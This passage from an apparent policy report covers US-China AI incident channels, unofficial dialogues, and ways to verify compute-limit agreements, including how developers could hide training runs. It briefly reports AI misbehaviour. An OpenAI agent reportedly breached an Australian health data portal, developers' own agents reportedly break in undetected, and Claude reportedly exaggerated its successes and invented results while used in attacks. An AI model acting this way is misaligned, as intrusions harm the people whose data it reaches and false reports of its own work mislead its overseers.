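The example is also simpler than many real cases. A criminal in Brazil might run a Chinese open-weight model on a rented American server without the model's developer knowing. The most practical rule is that the country where the computers are has to respond, because its police can switch them off. Other countries also need warnings, and a channel between Washington and Beijing doesn't provide them. VOA reports that Australia, for example, said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals.

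### Keeping the channel open

China has often cut off communication with the United States during disputes. It suspended several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If Beijing treated an AI channel the same way, the channel would fail when both countries needed it.

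Regular use would make this less likely. American and Soviet operators sent test messages over their hotline every hour, so silence would itself have been a signal. The two AI offices could exchange a daily test message and hold a joint exercise twice a year. Their governments could also agree in writing not to suspend the channel in response to sanctions or a dispute over Taiwan. China could break that promise, but it would have to do so openly.

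The channel grew out of trade talks, which is a weakness. Bessent and He are also responsible for the trade truce, and either side might use AI as leverage in trade negotiations. The leaders' talks on AI survived the new chip curbs in November, but neither side had a working channel to lose at the time.

### Unofficial dialogues

Diplomats call official talks Track I and meetings of scholars, retired officials and other private citizens Track II. People in Track II can explore an idea without committing their governments, and can keep meeting when officials refuse to.

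Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held such a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants have worked on common definitions of AI terms, which the official dialogue still lacks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together leading scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval or carry out cyberattacks on its own.

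It is hard to trace a government's decision to an unofficial meeting of experts. American and Chinese experts had discussed AI and nuclear weapons for years before Biden and Xi reached their understanding in Peru on human control over nuclear use, so the idea may have come from those discussions. But the United States had already announced its own policy of human control in 2022, and might have proposed it to Xi anyway. Convincing evidence would be an official's account of where a proposal came from, or a phrase that appeared in an unofficial text before it appeared in an official one.

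Governments also send messages through unofficial contacts. Wang Yi set out China's hopes for AI talks on 23 October at a meeting with John Thornton, a co-chair of the Asia Society's board, and the columnist Thomas Friedman, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing published his remarks the same day, so the meeting was more like a press statement than a private exploration of ideas.

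### China's proposals for global governance

Wang told the two Americans that China and the United States should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". China has proposed such rules since October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. It calls for human control, testing based on risk and a larger role for developing countries and the United Nations. It also says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and barriers that disrupt the supply of AI technology.

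That last part is an objection to American export controls. The Chinese delegates who changed the subject in Geneva were therefore following their government's published position, in which access to technology is part of AI governance. American officials usually treat safety and access separately.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping poorer countries build AI skills. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. By July 2026 it had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These proposals appeal to countries with few chips and no frontier developer, and American policy offers those countries less. The proposals are much vaguer about what a Chinese developer would have to do before releasing a dangerous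 model.

The Trump administration rejects the whole approach. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two governments disagree about where their talks should lead. They can still run an incident channel, which needs no world organisation, but to set up "joint guardrails" they would have to decide whether the rules apply to their two countries or to everyone.

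### The case that talks serve delay

Many analysts think Beijing sees the talks mainly as a way to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) similarly argues that at the May summit Beijing wanted to hold off new tariffs and export controls.

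The Los Angeles Times describes an older pattern that adds to this suspicion. China says it is behind, asks for allowances and gets an agreement that Washington later regrets, as happened with China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Remler therefore wants American negotiators to keep their expectations realistic.

Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, complains in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. His description of American policy is fair, and Bessent said much the same on 10 November.

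If the talks were giving China time, we would expect Washington to have held back its controls, but the evidence that it did is mixed. The rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, so the talks did not stop it. They may have delayed or softened other measures that never became public. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, says China's gains from the summits include an easing of the American technology embargo.

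The sceptics' case is strongest against talks that require concessions. By the estimates given earlier, closing the rental route might gain the United States one to three months, so postponing such a rule to keep Beijing in talks could sacrifice a real advantage. An incident channel requires only paying some engineers and sharing a little information about accidents, so China gains almost nothing by prolonging negotiations over it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still sees value in dialogue for understanding the risks and building confidence.

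American officials can test whether Beijing is stalling by asking for small steps with deadlines. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Before then, each government could name the office that will handle messages on the channel, send a test message and share a one-page definition of an incident. None of these steps requires China to slow its developers or the United States to sell chips, so a refusal would be hard to explain except as stalling. Washington would have to meet the same deadline, and it has not yet decided which office would handle its messages.

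## Checking that an agreement is kept

A government that limits its own developers under an agreement needs to verify that its rival has done the same. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the US-China dialogue and incident channel include no verification. The promise about military decisions doesn't include any either. A promise to talk needs little checking, but a halt to large training runs would need a great deal, because a developer can train a model without outsiders noticing.

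### Five steps, each partly political

| Step | Engineering | Political judgement |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule | Find a quantity that both sides can measure | What to limit, and at what level |
| Find what a violation must leave visible | Work out the chips, power and staff it needs | Whether the rule covers military sites |
| Choose means to see it | Learn what each method can detect | How much secrecy to give up |
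| Estimate missed violations and false alarms | Measure both in trials | How much cheating to tolerate |
| Agree on what follows a finding | Work out how long proof takes | Penalties, and who imposes them |

The White House Accord of September 2026 is worded too loosely to check. In it, the companies say they "believe" that each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls. A former official who negotiated security agreements with foreign investors says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise.

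Someone could check compliance with a rule such as "No party will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations." *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Four of the proposals set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Engineers can say what it would take to enforce each ceiling, but a model trained just below any of them might still be dangerous.

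### What a large training run leaves visible

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a developer wants to reach it in 100 days on H100 chips. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the developer gets 40% of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds.

Work per chip = 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations

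Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 29,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the site needs roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use. Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 kilowatt per chip, which would give 29 megawatts.

Both figures are well above the 10 megawatts at which they think satellites can reliably spot a data centre, but the developer can get below that level in several ways.

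| How the developer does it | Chips per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| Five linked sites, 100 days | 5,800 | 8 MW |
| One site, 500 days | 5,800 | 8 MW |
| One site, 100 days, with algorithms that need a tenth of the work | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| Five linked sites, 100 days, with the better algorithms | 580 | 0.8 MW |

A cheater who spreads the work across several sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. If inspectors would find a single large site with 95% probability and each of five small ones with 30%, they would still find at least one of the five 83% of the time. If the chance per small site is only 10%, this drops to 41%. The sites also have to exchange a lot of data, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises negotiators to assume that developers will learn to do this with little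 loss of speed.

Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. With the improvement in the table, the developer can train an equally capable model without breaking the 10²⁶ limit. The parties would have to lower the limit to 10²⁵, and then lower it again. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴. On the assumptions above, reaching that limit takes only 292 chips and 0.4 megawatts, so satellites would be of little help and the agreement has to rely on knowing where the chips are. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They think verification can allow time to prepare defences against a new ability before it spreads.

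A developer can also stay within a limit on training and then use a great deal of compute afterwards. It might improve the model by trial and error or let it reason for much longer before it answers. During trial-and-error training, the model spends most of its time generating answers, so from outside the chips seem to be serving customers. Scher and colleagues' agreement has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training, but that limit doesn't stop anyone from running a million copies of a finished model.

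### Which methods exist

| Method | Status in November 2026 | Needs the rival's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Private estimates exist; an international register is only proposed | Yes, for a full count |
| Location checks on chips | Early commercial software; use in an agreement is only proposed | Yes |
| Satellite images of buildings and heat | Exist | No |
| Electricity records | Exist at power companies; sharing them is only proposed | Yes |
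| Inspections | Exist for nuclear sites; only proposed for AI data centres | Yes |
| Records of computing work | In trial | Yes |
| Protected whistleblowers | Exist in some national laws; only proposed for an agreement | Partly |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI weapons even then, so the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen would be hard to verify. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, also finds that verification methods vary in maturity and need more testing. The five-year forecast depends on governments paying for the work, which neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to do.

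### Counting chips and locating them

Epoch AI has found the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it has traced only 15% of them to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for 34 training runs of the size in the example.

New chips are easier to count than old ones. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and only three companies make the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the packaging plant and follow it to a declared data centre. They would also have to register Huawei's chips, so China would have to let inspectors into its factories.

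A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in Singapore sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer. If the answer arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen. The check can place a chip in a region but not in a particular building, and it fails if someone can extract the chip's secret key and leave it in Singapore. It can catch a smuggler, but a government with a chip laboratory might defeat it. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025.

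### Power and heat seen from outside

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large water-cooled equipment, often with cooling towers. This combination is unusual, as only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

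The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the agencies also face opponents who hide their sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site, even one with 100,000 chips.

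Electricity records can reveal a site that draws the same power day and night, but such a site could be a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States alone has 137 known ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Satellites and meters are therefore best used to decide where to send inspectors.

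### Inspections and records of computing work

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips and has secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose 60 of the declared chips at random and ask to see them, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips are missing, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. This works only if the inspectors choose the chips and the operator has no time to bring any back.

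Seeing a chip does not show what it has been doing. For that, Harack and colleagues propose a method that works roughly like this.

1. A device on the chips or the network cables records a fingerprint of the data, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data but does not reveal them.
2. The developer declares what work the chips did.
3. It later brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both governments guard. The fingerprints show whether these are the same data.
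4. Computers there test whether the work followed the rule, and can repeat a random part of it to see whether they get the declared result.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Some of the technology for checking agreements already works. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, joined Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in a demonstration in which each party inspected the program and then ran it on data that the others could not see. They used confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this feature is secure enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

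Devices separate from the chips may be the safer choice. Harack and colleagues argue that nobody can fully check the inside of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China could never be sure what an American chip was reporting. A simple device on a network cable can use older technology that both sides can examine, and engineers might develop one within months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using such devices to record everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, but it does not cover hidden data centres.

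Sensors that measure the electric current supplied to chips are at an earlier stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests them on a single Nvidia H200, including cases in which training is hidden inside work declared as serving. Monitoring a real site would be much harder. A developer with 300,000 declared chips could do the 10²⁶ run on just under 10% of them, so sensors that can account for the work only to within 15% would miss it.

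### Whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the simplest method to set up, because they need no new technology. How well a programme works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If 300 employees know and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 78%. If only 30 know, it is 14%. These estimates assume that employees decide independently, which is doubtful where the police watch all of them.

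Existing laws protect people who report to their own government. But an engineer in Beijing who told an American inspector about a secret data centre would probably be prosecuted for espionage, as would an American engineer who told a Chinese inspector. An agreement would have to make such reports legal, limit them to violations of its own rules, and offer the employee and close relatives somewhere safe to live, terms that few governments would find easy to accept.

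### Missed violations and false alarms

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the developer says it is, that this work follows the rule, that known data centres do no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in the first three tasks but only 40% of hidden data centres, the agreement is about 40% reliable, and raising the 90% to 99% would not help. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus most on monitoring known sites.

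Several methods can be used for the same task, but their mistakes also add up. For example, three independent methods might each detect half of all hidden sites and wrongly flag 5% of innocent ones.

| When inspectors act | Hidden sites caught | False alarms per 1,000 innocent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Any one method raises an alarm | 88% | 143 |
| At least two agree | 50% | 7 |
| All three agree | 13% | Fewer than 1 |

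Engineers can produce this table, but the choice of row depends on what a government fears. A government worried about a secret project will prefer the first row, while one worried about exposing its industry's secrets will prefer the second. The figures would be worse if the methods were not independent. For instance, a security service that can silence the staff can probably tamper with the sensors as well.

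### Seeing enough without exposing secrets

An inspector who can see enough to check a training run may also see the model's weights, the training methods or the military unit that uses them. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security. It also applies to the inspectors, who have to keep their test questions secret.

A neutral data centre reduces the risk of leaking secrets during checks by limiting the information that leaves it. One "pass" or "fail" per day adds up to about 3,650 bits over ten years, while a one-terabyte file of model weights contains eight trillion bits. But both sides have to trust the data centre, and a government that receives only a "fail" has little evidence to show its parliament or its allies.

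Location is harder to keep secret, since a list of military data centres is also a list of targets. Negotiators could exempt military sites, but one exempt site with 29,000 chips would be enough for the whole run. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping chips in sealed, monitored containers that report what the chips do without revealing exactly where they are, though nobody has built such a system. An easier step, which governments can take now, is to keep civilian AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could visit later without seeing it.

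A refusal to admit inspectors is also hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as nuclear inspectors do. But Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to overthrow him. Iraq had already destroyed most of its banned weapons, but his obstruction helped persuade other governments that it still had them.

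### What follows a finding

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections shows why states should agree in advance on how to investigate suspicious activity. Harack and colleagues attribute the lack of inspections partly to the great powers' doubt that secret violations would seriously threaten them, and partly to fear for the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States could ask questions or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but had no right to send inspectors. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the military cause in 1992.

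For AI, Baker and colleagues list responses that become more severe as doubts grow: a request for an explanation, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned, and partial penalties. The order is sensible, but the steps have to be fast. Suppose a satellite detects the 100-day training run on day 40. If the rival has two weeks to explain and inspectors then need 30 days to gain access, they arrive on day 84. A rule that paused the suspect chips within a week of an unanswered question would be much more useful, though an innocent developer would lose several days' work with every false alarm.

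### How much cheating a state can tolerate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that states can accept imperfect verification even on important matters. US secretary of state George Shultz told senators in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the treaty's successive layers of checks were enough. These checks included inspections of missile bases and a permanent watch at the gate of a missile factory in each country. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

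Shultz could accept some uncertainty because each side had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance. The treaty's end also shows that detecting a violation is not enough to stop it. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, failed to change Russia's behaviour, and withdrew in 2019.

A government may see a hidden training run as more like a few extra missiles or a decisive weapon, depending on beliefs about AI that no inspector can test. If a secret run would gain China three months, Washington might accept a 20% chance of missing it while holding a seven-month lead. With a two-month lead, or if it believed that the first superintelligence would give its owner lasting power, it might find even a 5% chance unacceptable. Beijing has to make the same judgement while behind, when a secret American run might put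 the United States out of reach. Negotiators should settle how large a violation they need to catch, and how soon, before engineers design the sensors, because a system that finds 29,000 chips in a month is very different from one that finds 300 in a week.

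## Contributing to AI security work without a technical background

Lawyers, diplomats, intelligence analysts, translators and people who run exercises all contribute to AI security, though most of them could not train a model. If an engineer designs a sensor that can find 300 hidden chips in a week, for example, someone else has to decide whether 300 chips matter, draft the clause that lets inspectors install the sensor, and persuade Beijing to sign it.

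| Product | Who commissions it | Non-technical skill | Technical knowledge that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Intelligence agencies, ministries, developers | Judging who wants to do harm and has the means | What a model adds to what an attacker can already do |
| Draft rule or licence condition | Regulators such as BIS | Legal drafting | The unit the rule counts in, and what it leaves out |
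| Negotiating brief | Foreign ministries, treasuries | Knowing what the other side wants and has already said | Which topics would give away an advantage |
| Exercise | Defence ministries, think tanks | Writing a believable crisis and running the room | Enough to describe the AI system, with an engineer checking |
| Country analysis | Foreign ministries, think tanks | Language and knowledge of institutions | Enough to tell a research result from an advertisement |
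| Investigation of misuse | AI developers | Working out who is behind an account and why | How to read account records with an engineer's help |
| Procurement terms | Defence ministries, other agencies | Contract negotiation | How a model fails, refuses and changes after delivery |

The last column requires only a little technical knowledge, but it is hard to do without. A lawyer who buys trucks for an army may not realise that the supplier of an AI model can change it every few weeks. A lawyer who knows this will ask for notice before each update, a list of the tasks the model refuses, and the right to keep using the old version for a while. Terms like these might have prevented some of the surprises the Pentagon had with Claude.

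Some AI security work requires almost no knowledge of AI. For example, anyone who had read China's Global AI Governance Initiative could have warned the American delegation to Geneva that the Chinese side would probably raise export controls.

### Intelligence analysts on misuse teams

Developers employ investigators to find out who is misusing their models. Ben Nimmo, a former journalist and NATO press officer, was the principal investigator on OpenAI's early reports about covert propaganda. Before joining the company, he devised the Breakout Scale, which rates a campaign from 1 to 6 by how far it spreads beyond the accounts that started it. OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, covered five campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, and rated none of them above 2. Using the scale requires no knowledge of how language models work, yet it measured what officials cared about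 most, which was whether the campaigns had reached an audience.

In February 2025 OpenAI described accounts that had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a surveillance tool. According to the pitches, the tool monitored protests in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese security services. The investigators noted that the users wrote in Chinese, worked during mainland China's office hours and kept the pace of people typing by hand. An analyst who knows how Chinese contractors sell to the police can judge whether such a pitch describes a working product or one the seller only hopes to build.

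Engineers built the tools that search for related accounts. OpenAI said these tools let it finish the 2024 investigations in days instead of weeks or months. The engineers and analysts could not have done each other's work, but the analysts' work is harder for outsiders to check because it rests on judgement about small pieces of evidence that the company rarely publishes in full.

### The nuclear agency's filter

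The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. The NNSA and Anthropic then built a filter to tell dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or arms control.

The NNSA could not share its test questions and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so the agency's specialists wrote a list of warning signs that they could give the company. Anthropic's engineers used the list to generate several hundred artificial conversations and to build the filter, and the specialists checked the results. The filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous conversations in the test and flagged none of the harmless ones.

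In real use, the filter raised false alarms, some of them on conversations about news from the Middle East. This was predictable because, if 100 of the test conversations were harmless, a clean result rules out only false alarm rates above about 3%. A 3% rate would produce 300 false alarms in 10,000 harmless conversations. Anthropic dealt with the problem by having a second system review related conversations together.

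The case is a good model for dividing work, but the NNSA's specialists did have technical training, since judging a question about weapons design takes a weapons scientist. They had no background in AI and did not need one. The policy staff did the less visible work of finding a form of the list that the agency could legally share.

### Policy staff at government institutes

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Lawyers and policy staff had to settle what the institute could see and what it could tell others. By November, American and British engineers had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the agreement, they would have had to wait for the public release.

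The British institute also provided the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The scientists decided what the evidence supported, while the secretariat did the ordinary but quite difficult civil service work of collecting comments from governments that disagreed about AI and keeping the report on schedule.

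People can also contribute just by speaking the right language. In the testing network's third joint test, for example, human judges with the relevant language skills caught failures that AI judges had missed.

### A comment on the remote-access rule

US agencies usually have to consider public comments on their rules, and anyone may send one. For example, a political scientist who studies Southeast Asia might comment on the November 2026 rule about renting AI chips to Chinese companies.

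She first checks the deadline, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets at 60 days after publication. BIS announced the rule on 15 November but published it on 19 November, so the 60 days end on 18 January 2027. That is Martin Luther King Day, and deadlines that fall on a federal holiday normally move to the next working day. Both Morrison Foerster and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) give 19 January. She plans to send hers a week early.

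The rule requires a licence when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. It rests on the contested assumption that several smaller rentals at unconnected sites are not a concern. That was a safe assumption when developers had to put all the chips in one place to train a model. Verification specialists now advise negotiators to expect developers to train across several sites with little loss of speed.

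She leaves two other issues alone because she has no special knowledge of either and other people will comment on them. WilmerHale points out that the rule never defines "remote access", and a lawyer could write a whole comment on whether BIS has authority over computing services.

She imagines a Chinese developer renting 750 H100 chips at each of four data centres in four countries. At 15,832 TPP per chip, each site provides about 11.9 million TPP, which is just under the limit, but together the four sites provide almost four times the limit.

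Before questioning an engineer, an analyst without a technical background works out what answer would change her mind. Asking "Is distributed training feasible?" would get her a long answer. Four sites of equal size get more done than one unless splitting the work between them wastes over 75% of the computing time, so she asks whether the loss would be above or below 75%.

The engineer refers her to Prime Intellect, an American start-up that trained a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents in 2024. It reported using 83% of its available computing time. At that rate, the four sites would do 3.3 times the work of one. But the run used only about 100 chips, and training larger models requires exchanging more data. A more sceptical engineer guesses that 3,000 chips would lose half their time. Four sites would still do twice the work of one, so the comment does not depend on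 which figure is right. It should give both figures and say that the second is a guess.

Next she checks whether her imaginary developer could evade the rule as worded. Under BIS's reading of the 2023 rules, its other test is whether a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre. If each site has 2,000 chips, the developer's 750 are 37.5%, so it passes.

It is less clear whether the four sites count as "linked". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked sites as connected, physically or digitally, so that they work as a single pooled resource. A customer that joins four sites with its own software may have created such a pool without the operators knowing. Law firms' summaries of the definition also differ. In Katten's, linked sites share resources, balance workloads *or* replicate data as a unified whole, while Morrison Foerster's has *and*. With "and",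 a developer's sites might not count as linked if it never copies data between them, so she has to read the definition in the rule itself.

Even the stricter reading leaves a gap. It requires a chip seller to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them, but a data centre in Malaysia has no obvious duty to ask what a customer rents in Brazil. The developer can therefore break the rule without any seller or operator having "knowledge" of it.

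**The proposed text.** A complaint leaves the agency to find the remedy, so she drafts one:

> Data centers are also "linked" when companies with the same ultimate parent use them together to train one model, even if the operators are unconnected. Before providing more than 1,200,000 aggregate TPP to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, a data center must obtain a signed statement of the aggregate TPP that the company and its affiliates rent elsewhere.

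The second sentence has a lower limit so that a Chinese retailer renting 50 chips for its website does not have to fill in a form. She also looks for ways to evade her own text. A developer could rent 75 H100s at a time, just below the new limit, but it would need 40 sites to collect 3,000 chips, and each extra site slows the work and adds an operator who might talk. The developer could also lie, but BIS could then cite the false statement when it restricted the parent company, and a false statement is easier to prove than an intention to evade. A front company with hidden Chinese owners would still get through, and she should admit this in the comment.

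Comments from industry bodies are good models for layout. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) opened its comment on another BIS rule with the rule's title, Federal Register citation and two reference numbers, then gave numbered recommendations. For the remote-access rule, the reference numbers are RIN 0694-AK50 and Docket No. 261116-0005. A busy official should find the proposed text on the first page and the arithmetic behind it on the second.

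Public comments sometimes lead agencies to change their rules. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was revising its chip rules "in response to requests from the public". The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024) likewise described the October 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment as partly a response to comments on the 2022 version. "The public" here may well mean chip companies, which have lawyers in Washington and commercial reasons to write. An academic's comment carries less weight, but the agency gets few comments from people without a commercial interest in the rules.

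Her comment is also less likely than usual to change the rule because the rule is already in force and BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The officials who read her comment may not be able to change the text, so she should send copies to those two bodies and to the congressional committees that oversee export controls.

### Common errors and how to spot them

Many people expect the worst AI accident to happen in China. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that he thinks this expectation comes from analogies to past disasters. Chernobyl happened under an authoritarian government and the Bhopal chemical disaster in a developing country, and China is both authoritarian and a developing country. When Ding checked the analogy against China's own record, he found that the country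 often leads the world in measures of safety in civil aviation and nuclear power, and that American regulators held it up as a model when they were helping India with air safety.

His research also explains some of the improvement in aviation. Chinese staff were afraid to report mistakes because they expected punishment, and the authorities responded by punishing people who failed to report. For anyone designing an incident channel, this suggests that a Chinese reporting system could work without the protections American pilots have. But aviation is also an analogy, and AI incidents can be harder to notice than plane crashes. A developer can miss break-ins by its own agents for a week. Ding described several of his findings as initial, too. Readers can test an analogy by asking which feature of the older case produced the result and whether AI shares it.

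A vague claim such as "AI could enable terrorists to build biological weapons" gives an official nothing to act on. A usable version would specify the kind of group, the step at which it now fails, how the model would help with that step, and what help the group could get from a search engine instead. If a threat assessment would read the same with any other technology in place of AI, its writer probably didn't work out these details.

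An official who cannot check technical claims may come to depend on one person who can. The sign is that every number in a paper traces back to the same source, sometimes through three different footnotes. Relying on a single source of legal advice carries the same risk. Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates in the remote-access rule, but the rule's own summary mentions only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Someone advising an Emirati data centre should read the regulation before trusting either summary. Consulting a second engineer takes an hour, and the most useful thing to ask him is where he disagrees with the first.

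**Readers without a technical background can spot when a policy paper treats a developer's claim as fact.** In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. The claim may be right, but security researchers complained that the report left out the technical traces that would have let other companies look for the same attackers. A policy paper that changes "Anthropic said" to "China did" adds certainty without adding evidence. Readers can check whether a paper attributes the claim to the company, then ask who could verify it and what the company gains if people believe it. By that test, the most credible part of the report was that Claude had exaggerated its successes and invented some results, because this was embarrassing for Anthropic.

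### Routes in

In 2018, newcomers had to put together their own training. *Syllabus* (Zwetsloot, 2018) is a reading list that grew out of a two-week bootcamp at Yale and was meant partly for people from international relations who wanted to work on AI. Much of it is about bargaining, signalling, deterrence and the verification of agreements, and Zwetsloot notes that almost none of the readings on these concepts mention AI. Those readings have aged well, while the chapters on AI itself are long out of date. He also admitted that the list leaned heavily towards Western views and covered little about economic competition or domestic politics, which later drove much of American chip policy.

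There are now several organised routes.

- **Fellowships.** The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Zwetsloot went on to co-found, pays people to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. GovAI runs three-month research fellowships. Schmidt Sciences supports early-career academics such as Ding through its AI2050 programme.
- **Government posts.** Export control offices, foreign ministries and intelligence agencies hire lawyers and country specialists through their normal recruitment. Many of the American posts require citizenship and a security clearance that can take months.
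- **Testing institutes.** The British institute hires policy and operations staff as well as researchers.
- **Universities.** Security studies programmes teach the older theory, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology employs analysts and translators who work on AI.

Some people enter the field by producing something useful before anyone hires them. Ding began studying Chinese AI in 2017 and came across a 500-page book on the country's AI strategy by a government-affiliated think tank and the research arm of the technology company Tencent. As far as he could tell, nobody in his field had read it. He emailed translated extracts to a few colleagues at GovAI, and the emails grew into a newsletter, ChinAI. He translates blogs and magazine articles as well as official papers, because he thinks readers who look only at the party and the government miss much of what happens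 in China. His readers were surprised, for example, by how many Chinese groups were developing their own safety tests.

There is little evidence that the formal programmes work. They tend to publish where their alumni went, but seldom what happened to the applicants they rejected. Suppose a fellowship with 20 places reports that 14 of its fellows work in AI policy two years later. If 10 of the 20 applicants who narrowly missed a place do too, the programme added four people to the field. At $100,000 per fellow, each of those four cost $500,000, compared with $143,000 if all 14 are counted. That could still be a good use of the money. Programmes already have the names of the applicants they rejected and could ask them where they work now.

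### Funding, conflicts of interest and narrow recruitment

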